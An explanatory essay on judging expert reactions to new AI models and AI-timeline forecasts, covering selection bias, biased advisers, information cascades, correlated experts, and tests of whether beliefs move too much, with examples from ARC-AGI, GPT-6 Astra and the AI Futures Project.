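People who are astonished by a new AI model often say so in public, and others pass it on, while those who feel indifferent usually write nothing. The posts a listener reads can therefore give a false picture, even if they are all honest and written by researchers with excellent judgement.

### How many astonished posts should an ordinary release produce?

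Suppose 200 researchers try every new model, and each has a 2% chance of being astonished by an ordinary one, perhaps because they happened to test something it does well. An ordinary release will then astonish four researchers on average, and has a 98% chance of astonishing at least one. If a real breakthrough has a 10% chance of astonishing each researcher, it will astonish about 20.

A listener who knows of four astonished researchers needs to ask how they came to hear of those four.

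| How the listener found four astonished researchers | Bayes factor for a breakthrough |
|---|---|
| Picked four at random, and all were astonished | 625 |
| Asked a panel of 20 chosen beforehand | 160 |
| Read a news feed that shows four such posts whenever at least four exist | 1.8 |
| Asked all 200 | about 1/28,000 |

In the top row, each reaction is five times as likely after a breakthrough, so all four together are 625 times as likely. The feed would almost certainly show four posts after a breakthrough, but it would also have a 57% chance of showing four after an ordinary release, so the posts are nearly worthless as evidence. In the bottom row, four is the typical number for an ordinary release and far too few for a breakthrough. Most people who follow AI on social media see a feed like this one, but they can easily reason as if the four had been picked at random.

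The panel solves the problem because the listener also hears from people who were not astonished. If none of the 20 were, the Bayes factor would be 0.18, which is good evidence against a breakthrough. A feed can't supply this evidence, because it looks the same whether the other 196 researchers were unimpressed or hadn't seen the release. But the panel works only if the organizers choose its members before the release and nearly all of them answer. If only the astonished members reply, the panel is no better than the feed. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same people on a schedule, regardless of recent events. A listener can make a rough version by listing ten researchers before the next big release, then looking up what each one said and counting silence as a lack of astonishment.

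Choosing a panel beforehand does not help if the whole field leans one way. Emrik, a commenter on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), pointed out that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all philosophers surveyed. Studying religion may have persuaded some of them, but many probably chose the subject because they already believed. Similarly, people who study the effects of very powerful AI often chose to do so because they expected it to arrive, so their average forecast may be too early. A change in that forecast can still be informative.

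Companies can also influence who speaks first by choosing who gets early access. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complained that enthusiasts had got an early look and sceptics had not. He added in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that early enthusiasm has often faded. If he is right about who got access, first-day reactions deserve an extra discount, and most listeners lose nothing by waiting a few weeks.

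### Why a biased adviser can be the most useful one

Many people who comment on AI have an interest in reacting a particular way. Laboratory staff often own shares in their employer, and investors want the price to rise. Critics have reputations to protect, and journalists find it easier to sell a story about a triumph or a flop than one about a model that did about as well as expected. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", as Bauschard (2026) reports in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do whatever people can. Outside specialists disagreed, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Brockman may have been sincere, but a company's president is likely to praise any flagship product, so his praise has a Bayes factor close to 1.

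However, it would be a mistake to ignore everyone with an interest. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) uses a model of how leaders use advice to show that a rational leader can get more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy. It explains that a leader learns little when advisers recommend what they always recommend, but an unexpected recommendation is a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given.

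Suppose a listener thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being a breakthrough, and can ask one of three people whether it is impressive.

| Adviser | Chance of "yes" if it is a breakthrough | Chance of "yes" if it is ordinary | Listener's probability after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Enthusiast | 98% | 70% | 26% | 2% |

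The sceptic's praise has a Bayes factor of 15 and the enthusiast's only 1.4. The enthusiast's disappointment has a factor of 1/15.

Now suppose the listener would change careers only if the probability of a breakthrough were at least 60%. Only the sceptic can change this decision, because even a "yes" from the neutral adviser leaves the listener at 50%. A listener who would change careers unless the probability fell below 5% should ask the enthusiast instead. In both cases the best adviser leans the same way as the listener. Calvert concluded that rational people should sometimes seek out advice that is likely to support what they already think, which psychologists call selective exposure and usually regard as a fault.

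The argument depends on the sceptic rarely praising ordinary models. A sceptic's conversion makes a good story, and some sceptics may enjoy the attention. If the chance of praise for an ordinary model rose from 2% to 10%, the Bayes factor would fall from 15 to 3, and the listener's final probability would be 43% instead of 79%. If there are 50 prominent sceptics, each with a 2% chance of praising an ordinary model, an average of one will praise each ordinary release. The listener should therefore decide whose praise would count before reading any.

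A sceptic's remaining unimpressed is weak evidence against a breakthrough, but never evidence for one. Geoffrey Miller, another commenter on Clarke's post, warned that people who don't take Marcus seriously may react to his pessimism by expecting AGI even sooner. That reaction would make sense only if Marcus were more likely to criticize good models than bad ones.

### François Chollet and o3

François Chollet is the best-known case of an impressed sceptic. In 2019 he published ARC-AGI, a test of small visual puzzles that people find easy and that a program cannot solve by remembering similar ones. He thought language models lacked the ability to adapt to new tasks. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls his complaint that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. The test results supported his view, as the best score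 from OpenAI's GPT models rose only from 0% to 5% between 2020 and 2024.

On 20 December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said everyone would need to update their intuitions about AI.

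Chollet rarely gave praise, but this praise partly served his interests. His organization, ARC Prize, gains when a leading company treats its test as important, and it had presented the scores at OpenAI's launch event. Chollet had also long argued that the best route to AGI was a neural network guiding a search through possible programs. He thought o3 was doing something like this, so its success was partly a success for his theory. If these interests raised his chance of praising an ordinary advance from 2% to 6%, the Bayes factor would be 5 instead of 15, and a listener who started at 20% would end at 56%.

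Chollet also gave several reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. Even at the cheaper setting, each puzzle cost about $26, while a person would do it for about $5. A combination of much cheaper programs from ARC Prize's own contest could already score 81% on a similar set. He said o3 was not AGI because it still failed on some very easy puzzles, and he thought it might score below 30% on a harder version of the test.

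For about a year, his caution seemed better justified than his astonishment. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which was not the version he had tested, scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test. But in December 2026, less than two years later, four teams in ARC Prize's contest scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The previous year's winner had scored 24%.

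A third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the AI into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% at the launch in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. Chollet then said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). By this time he was no longer a sceptic who rarely gave praise, so the fact that he was impressed deserved less weight than in 2024. But his statement was more useful than just calling the result surprising, because it compared the result with his earlier expectation.

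In retrospect, Chollet was right in 2024 that AI had gained a new kind of ability. Readers who concluded from his surprise that AGI was about to arrive claimed more than he did.

The same test shows how interests affect the choice of numbers. OpenAI's announcement highlighted Astra's second score on ARC-AGI-3, 99.9%, EconoTimes reported in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard set-up the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while in the set-up that produced the higher score it also keeps its earlier reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the software around the model. OpenAI had argued in July that the standard set-up misled people, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*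 (2026) blamed that set-up for an earlier model's poor result. OpenAI obviously prefers the larger number, but its argument is reasonable, since customers can use the higher-scoring settings too. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, and the higher one shows what Astra can do with suitable software.

Marcus reacted to Astra much as Chollet had to o3. He called it impressive and thought it was probably a genuine advance. He also found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra seemed to build them. His admission that OpenAI had made progress deserves extra weight because it went against his usual position, but his claim of vindication doesn't. Marcus also suggested trying Astra on the ten tasks in his 2024 bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. That would be a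 better test than anyone's reaction, because they chose the tasks long before Astra existed.

### When someone who expected more is disappointed

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025. If they were right, by August models might have been completing half of the software tasks that take people eight hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported that this had not happened and that there had been no very large jumps in progress, even though companies had greatly increased the scale of training.

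Greenblatt's disappointment was evidence against the fastest scenarios, from someone who had taken them seriously. But by Greenblatt's own figures, progress had sped up. The length of task that AI could complete had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. METR's estimate of that length passed eight hours in February 2026, six months after the post. A listener who heard only that Greenblatt was disappointed might have concluded that progress was slow. Disappointment, like surprise, depends on what the person expected, so the listener should also ask what that was.

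### What insiders know

Laboratory staff have some of the strongest interests, but they have also seen systems that nobody outside has. A listener can partly separate the effects of interests and inside knowledge by how specific a statement is. Suppose an employee says the company's next model will be amazing. If staff say this 98% of the time about strong models and 70% of the time about weak ones, the Bayes factor is only 1.4. Suppose instead that the employee names a difficult problem and a date by which AI will solve it. Staff might take that risk 20% of the time if they had seen the system come close and 2% if they hadn't, which would give a Bayes factor of 10. Demis Hassabis made a specific statement of this kind about a Millennium problem in 2025.

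*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed one who shares the leader's aims, or both. The leader may stop consulting the adviser who shares their aims to keep the better-informed one truthful. If the better-informed adviser becomes too biased, however, the leader does better to replace that adviser. Someone reading claims by an AI company's staff has less power than this leader, since the staff won't change what they say to keep one reader's trust. But staff who expect to be quoted when a predicted date arrives have some reason to be careful.

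Inside information can also spread until it looks like general agreement. Evan Gaensbauer, commenting on Clarke's post, remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach a particular milestone. Their reason was that smart people they trusted believed it. Gaensbauer talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Hassabis. The prediction came true about a year later. The dozen opinions were therefore worth about as much as one well-informed opinion.

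### How can everyone sensibly follow the crowd and be wrong?

Economists call one version of this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described it in 1992. Suppose researchers announce one after another whether they think a new model is a breakthrough, and each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. Each has run a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and hears the earlier announcements but not the earlier test results. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own test.

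If the first two researchers both say "breakthrough", both of their tests must have been positive. A third researcher whose test was negative has two positive results and one negative, and should also say "breakthrough". The fourth knows that the third would have said it whatever the third test showed, so the fourth should say it too. Everyone after that says the same. After 100 announcements, the public evidence is still only the first two tests, which justify 84% confidence.

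There is a 9% chance that the first two tests are both wrong. If the first two researchers disagree, their results cancel and the next two start from the same position. In the long run, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, even though nobody reasons incorrectly. If the researchers had published their test results instead of their conclusions, the majority of 100 tests would almost never have been wrong. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt found that cascades form consistently in laboratory experiments, and that misleading early signals can start a wrong cascade that later, better signals do not break.

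Real researchers don't speak in a fixed order, and they give reasons as well as conclusions. Reasons help only if the listener can assess them. Emrik noted that when someone says AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons, the listener may think they are judging the reasons when they are just trusting the speaker. The listener may then repeat the reasons to others, who mistake this for a second independent analysis.

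### How many independent experts is a group worth?

Experts who never copy one another can still make the same errors, because they read the same papers and use the same models. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of such experts provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. That number is easy to work out if all the experts are equally accurate and every pair's errors are equally correlated.

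Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity, such as the year AI will reach some milestone. Let v be the variance of each expert's error, which is its average squared size if the errors average zero, and let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. The variance of the error in their average estimate is

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For k independent experts it would be v/k. The two are equal when

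k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This k is the effective number of experts. As n grows, it approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, asking another 90 experts adds less than a fifth of an independent opinion. A single expert whose errors are unrelated to the group's would add much more.

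Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, measured such correlations by checking whether experts' estimates were too high or too low on questions with known answers. Eight experts on how radioactive material disperses after a nuclear accident had an average correlation of about 0.55. All eight erred in the same direction on 10 of their 23 test questions. Five investment managers forecasting office rents in Dutch cities had an average correlation of 0.32. By the formula, the eight experts are worth about 1.6 independent ones and the five managers about 2.2. This comparison is rough because Kallen and Cooke's correlations ignore the size of the errors.

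They could reject independence among the experts in only about half of a larger set of panels. Experts in the other half may still have been dependent, since most of the panels with few test questions fell in that half. Hardly any long-range AI forecasts have resolved, so nobody has comparable figures for them and a listener has to guess the correlation.

The correlation in the formula is between errors, not opinions. Two accurate thermometers nearly always agree because both follow the temperature, so their agreement is no reason to throw one away.

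### To whom do people defer about AI?

In October 2022, Sam Clarke suggested that most people who state a date for transformative AI have not worked it out for themselves. Listeners may treat each date as a separate opinion when they all come from about ten people. Clarke proposed that people say whom they are deferring to and how, and ask others how they arrived at their dates. One of Clarke's examples of a clear answer is "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to".

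Clarke also asked 91 users of two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, to name the three sources they deferred to most about AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other source. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky. Giving more points to respondents' first choices made little difference.

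Even this short list overstates the number of separate sources. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano with Cotra's model, Bio Anchors, because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Bio Anchors uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train very powerful AI. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, one reader argued that the model put this requirement far too high. Another defended it as the best model publicly available but agreed that its estimates were too high by orders of magnitude. If they were right, everyone who put their own numbers into the model may have made the same error, including people who thought they had formed an independent view.

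The survey has the selection problem described earlier, since anyone could answer and nobody was chosen beforehand. It also relied on people knowing where their opinions came from. Some may have named themselves as the source because that sounds better than deferring to someone else. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones. Cotra has since written that she defers heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, so a listener who now follows both Cotra and Greenblatt may be counting one opinion twice.

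### What if they agree because they saw the same evidence?

One could reply that experts often agree because the evidence is good. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasters then shortened their timelines. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people reconsidering their timelines in response to the same report, though plenty of sceptics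 remained.

These forecasters did not simply copy one another. Each judged METR's estimate to be sound, but none measured Anthropic's progress separately. Suppose a listener gives the estimate a 70% chance of being sound, and expects a careful reader to accept a sound estimate 90% of the time and a flawed one 60% of the time. Each independent acceptance then has a Bayes factor of 1.5, so two of them raise the listener's confidence from 70% to 84%. If the second reader merely followed the first, the listener's confidence should rise only to 78%.

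Agreement of this kind can at most make the listener certain that METR did its work well. METR's own uncertainty would remain, since it said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Narrowing that range would take a new measurement, by METR or someone else.

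## If experts keep being surprised in the same direction, should one move before they do?

When METR reported in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research, many forecasters brought forward their dates for advanced AI. Forecasts had also been too low for most language-model benchmarks in 2022 and for all four AI questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Someone who notices this pattern may suspect that the experts' next forecast is also too low and want to raise it before they are surprised again.

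### Correcting a forecast for a known lean

The simplest correction is to raise the next forecast by the average amount by which past results exceeded forecasts. In Hypermind's 2021 contest, the MATH result was 37.6 percentage points above the forecast and the MMLU result was 10.4 points above, an average of 24. A listener could have added 24 points to each median forecast for the end of 2025 in the AI Digest's survey.

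| Benchmark | Median forecast | Forecast plus 24 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 64% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 112% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 84% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 86% | 82% |

The correction would have helped a lot on Cybench and slightly on OSWorld, but it would have spoiled a nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath and produced an impossible score of 112% for SWE-Bench Verified. Even with that score capped at 100%, the average error would have grown from about 10 points to about 14.

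Two cases are too few to base a correction on. If the MATH result had come out a day later, after the question closed, the average correction would have been 2 points instead of 24. People answering in 2025 could also read about the earlier underestimates, and many already expected very fast progress. Adjusting their forecasts for a mistake they have already corrected will overshoot. The direction of forecasters' errors on one type of question also doesn't carry over to another, since the same respondents forecast far too little revenue for AI companies and too much public concern about AI.

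Results in the 2025 survey were still 6.6 points above the forecasts on average, but the four errors ranged from 7 points too high to 20 points too low, so this could easily be chance. A cautious listener would therefore apply only part of the average error. A standard formula for the share to apply is

share = t² / (t² + s²/n)

where t is how large a lean the listener thought likely beforehand, s is the spread of the individual errors (their standard deviation) and n is the number of errors. With a t of 6 points, an s of 12 and four errors, the share is one half, so the listener should add about 3 points. With 40 errors it would be 91%. The formula assumes that the errors are independent, and errors on several AI tests in one year are not, so the right share is smaller.

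Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three. By July 2026, newer data had raised the figure to about 75%.

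This is a better correction than the one for benchmarks, because it uses the same forecasters, the same scenario and many predictions. But Kokotajlo took the 75% figure into account in his next forecast, in August 2026, so anyone who then stretched that forecast by the same factor would have applied the correction twice.

Correcting for a bias that nobody has measured is riskier still. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists two forecasters' past estimates of when AGI would arrive. In 2021 Lifland's median was 2060, which allowed for the possibility that people go into AI because they already expect it to advance quickly. That was a reasonable concern, but by July 2022 Lifland had concluded that the wider crowd of forecasters, Lifland included, had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". Lifland then moved the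 median to 2050, and it has been earlier than that ever since.

### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2023 that people can sometimes find a bias in their own beliefs, even without a record of past errors, by asking what they expect to believe later. He had noticed that many people grew more worried about AI whenever they tried a new model, even if they had expected it to be better than the last one. If they could foresee both the better model and their reaction to it, they should have been more worried already.

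His example was GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". You would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is, and at 10% if it isn't. Your overall probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But because GPT-6 is far off and hard to imagine, you say 20% instead of 50% for the "scary smart" case, which lowers the total to 18%. Then GPT-6 arrives, it is as smart as you expected, and your estimate rises to 50%.

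Someone could make money from this inconsistency. They offer you a deal now: if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, you will sell them a ticket for $30. The ticket pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. You expect it to be worth $20 if GPT-6 is that smart, so you agree. If GPT-6 then does turn out scary smart, you will think the ticket is worth $50 but have to sell it for $30. This assumes that someone could still collect the money after a catastrophe.

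The same reasoning applies to a listener who foresees experts' surprise. Suppose you give fast progress a 40% chance. You also think there is a 70% chance that experts will be surprised again next year, which would raise your estimate to 60%. Even if your estimate would otherwise fall to zero, the average of the two outcomes, weighted by likelihood, is 42%, already above your current 40%. This is inconsistent, because a consistent reasoner's present estimate equals the weighted average of the estimates they might hold later.

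You could raise the 40% now, or you could react less next year, because astonishment that you confidently expected is weak evidence. Carlsmith's argument shows that one of your numbers must be wrong, but not which one. He generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more. But he also mentions people with a phobia of flying, who know they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They should not raise their estimate beforehand, because their later judgement will be worse. A listener who tends to get carried away by excited posts is in a similar position.

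Carlsmith found the problem in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that somebody would build the kind of AI that could cause one at 65%. Together, these figures imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI were built. He realized that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled the 5%. By the ceiling described earlier, he should have thought it less than 50% likely that he would ever raise his estimate that far. He was not sure that new evidence justified the change, and thought he might have been wrong before. In that case, he advises saying "oops" and adopting the better estimate. An expert's new estimate may therefore be right even if the old one made such a large change unlikely.

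One way to follow Carlsmith's advice is to decide in advance what each outcome would mean. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a forum post from October 2023, gives examples. Its writer expected Google's forthcoming Gemini model to be about as good as GPT-4. If it was much better, the writer would become slightly more confident that powerful AI was near, and if it was much worse, slightly less. The writer also thought significant AI-enabled interference in the 2024 US elections was 65% likely, but planned to change their views little either way, because AI was already clearly capable of this. The post also warns that such a list might make it harder to respond properly to unforeseen circumstances. A listener could make a similar list of experts' possible reactions to the next large release.

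### Why a belief can rise every year

A consistent reasoner can often predict which way their belief will move, so it is a mistake to conclude, as some people do, that anyone whose belief keeps rising should "just update all the way" to wherever it is heading. In an example Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. You think 10% of waterfalls are big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You will probably see no sign, and the chance will then rise to 10%. But you can't move to 10% now, because you might still see the sign, and the chance would then fall to zero.

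*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* applies this idea to a belief that rises for years. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a fundamental obstacle will stop AI from reaching a milestone. If the obstacle exists, researchers are equally likely to discover it in any of the next ten years. After one year without a discovery, the listener's confidence that AI will reach the milestone should rise from 50% to 53%. It should reach 67% after five years and 91% after nine. If there is no obstacle, the belief rises every year for ten years, even though the listener has reasoned perfectly. Someone who noticed the trend after five years and jumped to 100% would ignore a one-in-three chance that the obstacle exists.

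According to the post, a sudden change of view is sometimes right. If your only reason for doubting a claim was one obstacle, and somebody shows that the obstacle doesn't exist, you should drop the doubt at once rather than gradually.

A commenter on the post points out that a steady trend can even be a reason to move back toward your earlier view. If several people announced the same belief based on the same evidence, and you became slightly more confident each time, you may already be more confident than that evidence justifies. Someone who has raised their estimate of AI progress each time a mathematician expressed astonishment should check for this before raising it again.

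### How much movement is too much?

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test of whether someone's beliefs move too much or too little. The test works even if nobody else knows what evidence the person saw. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty at a probability p as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent reasoner, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

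The proof takes one line. If a belief moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A consistent reasoner's next belief q equals p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same holds for every later change.

Suppose you will toss a fair coin twice and are estimating the probability of two heads. You start at 25%, so your uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. Half the time the first toss is tails, and your estimate falls to zero, a movement of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to your initial uncertainty.

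If a belief starts at 10%, the squares of its changes should add up to 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09, on average by the time the question is settled. Moving from 10% to 30%, back to 10% and up to 30% again adds 0.04 each time, for a total of 0.12. This person has already exceeded the average for the whole process and is less certain than at the start.

However, 0.09 is only an average. A consistent reasoner who starts at 10% will end at 100% one time in ten, and a direct jump there adds 0.81 to the total movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that the total movement in a single sequence starting at 10% would have to exceed about 1.64 to reject consistency at the usual 5% level without knowing what kind of evidence the person was getting. That would take more than 40 moves between 10% and 30%. Showing that a single belief moved too little is even harder. In the example of the hidden obstacle, the ten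 yearly rises add up to only 0.03, compared with an expected 0.25, because the listener was lucky and never discovered an obstacle.

Many sequences of beliefs are more informative than one because lucky and unlucky sequences tend to cancel out. For 200 independent beliefs that start at 50%, the expected total movement is 50, and Augenblick and Rabin show that the actual total should fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time, whatever the evidence. With more ordinary statistical assumptions, the test can detect much smaller departures. They applied it to over 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Careless reporting also adds movement, but only implausibly careless reporting could explain the whole 20%.

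This test mainly detects beliefs that drift back towards 50%, so it is a poor way to find experts who are always too slow to raise their forecasts. Somebody who moved from 50% to 75% on every question would pass. To detect this slowness, a listener can average the changes over many questions, counting rises as positive and falls as negative. For consistent reasoners, the average should be close to zero.

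The measure also helps with the question of how often a belief about AI risk should move by at least one percentage point, which Thomas Kwa and Lawrence Chan, who both work on AI safety, have discussed. They agreed that it depends on how evidence arrives. If evidence arrives in a steady stream of small pieces, the belief should move that much in most weeks. If no evidence arrives until either AI takes over or ten years pass, a case Chan described, it should not move that often. They thought Chan's case hardly ever applies to someone sufficiently clever, who will usually find some clue in the meantime. Kwa believed that frequent small changes were reasonable for AI, while Chan was unsure whether most people should make them.

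Weekly changes of one point use only about 0.005 a year, so a belief that starts at 50% could move this way for almost 50 years before using up its budget of 0.25. Weekly changes of five points would use it up in less than two years. Kwa and Chan also noted that superforecasters make many small changes, and that rounding these off into fewer, larger ones makes their forecasts worse. But they advised against trying to move every week, because it is better to think about the question itself than about each news story.

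### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts with dates and reasons, so it is one of the few groups whose changes of mind outsiders can follow. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

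| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Before 2025, the changes had almost all been toward earlier dates. Lifland's median had moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035 and then 2032. This looks like slow learning, especially since each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates, which should push a forecast slightly later when there is no other news. But someone who tried to get ahead of the trend in April 2025 by moving to, say, 2028 would have seen Lifland move back to 2035 by November. A year later, moving to 2028 would have looked sensible again.

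The reversals of 2025 and early 2026 could be a sign of overreaction. Applying Augenblick and Rabin's test requires knowing how uncertain each forecaster was, because a three-year change may be large for one and trivial for another. The squared changes in a forecast's mean should add up, in expectation, to the fall in its variance. If each year in the table means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's squared changes up to April 2026 total about 6. If his forecast had a standard deviation of 5 years, its variance was 25, and there is no sign of excessive movement. If the standard deviation was only 2 years, the variance was 4, and he had moved more than expected even if AGI had already arrived and reduced the variance to zero. He described himself as highly uncertain, so the larger figure seems closer. This check is rough because the table gives medians instead of means. Lifland's changes add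 little evidence, since he and Kokotajlo share a model and much of their evidence.

They also seem to have changed their forecasts because of what they learned rather than because of their mood. In 2025 they moved their forecasts later because of errors in their earlier model, and because progress was slower than in *AI 2027*. In April 2026 they moved them earlier because the length of task AI could complete was growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought AI would have to manage three-year tasks before it could replace a company's programmers, but he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change is more suspect because it depends on his impression of one model.

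The largest change came in November. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, METR's report implied that AI was progressing at about 1.7 times its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that even in Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%. They moved their date for replacing a company's human researchers to 2027 and put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster.

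A result that was given a 4% chance can justify a large change in a forecast, but only if the result is real. Suppose METR's method would show a speed-up this large 90% of the time if there was one, and 10% if there was not. Someone who gave the speed-up a 4% chance beforehand should then give it only a 27% chance. One of the project's new calculations kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, which in effect treats the figure as correct. It gave a median of February 2027 for replacing human researchers. Simpler extrapolations, some based on Anthropic's own figures, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the new forecast did not depend on that calculation alone.

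Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people reacted too quickly. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to think that extra computing power for experiments explained much of the speed-up. Tadepalli also distrusted informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. METR had treated the polls as very loose evidence, but others had used them to explain the speed-up. From a survey of OpenAI's researchers, Tadepalli calculated a figure of only about 1.3 times, but that survey compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it understates the total benefit.

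Mowshowitz thinks many people were instead changing their minds later than they should have. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. But he also worries that some are now going too far. Both complaints could be right. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone might have given too little weight to months of consistent reports from the companies and then too much to a single new estimate.

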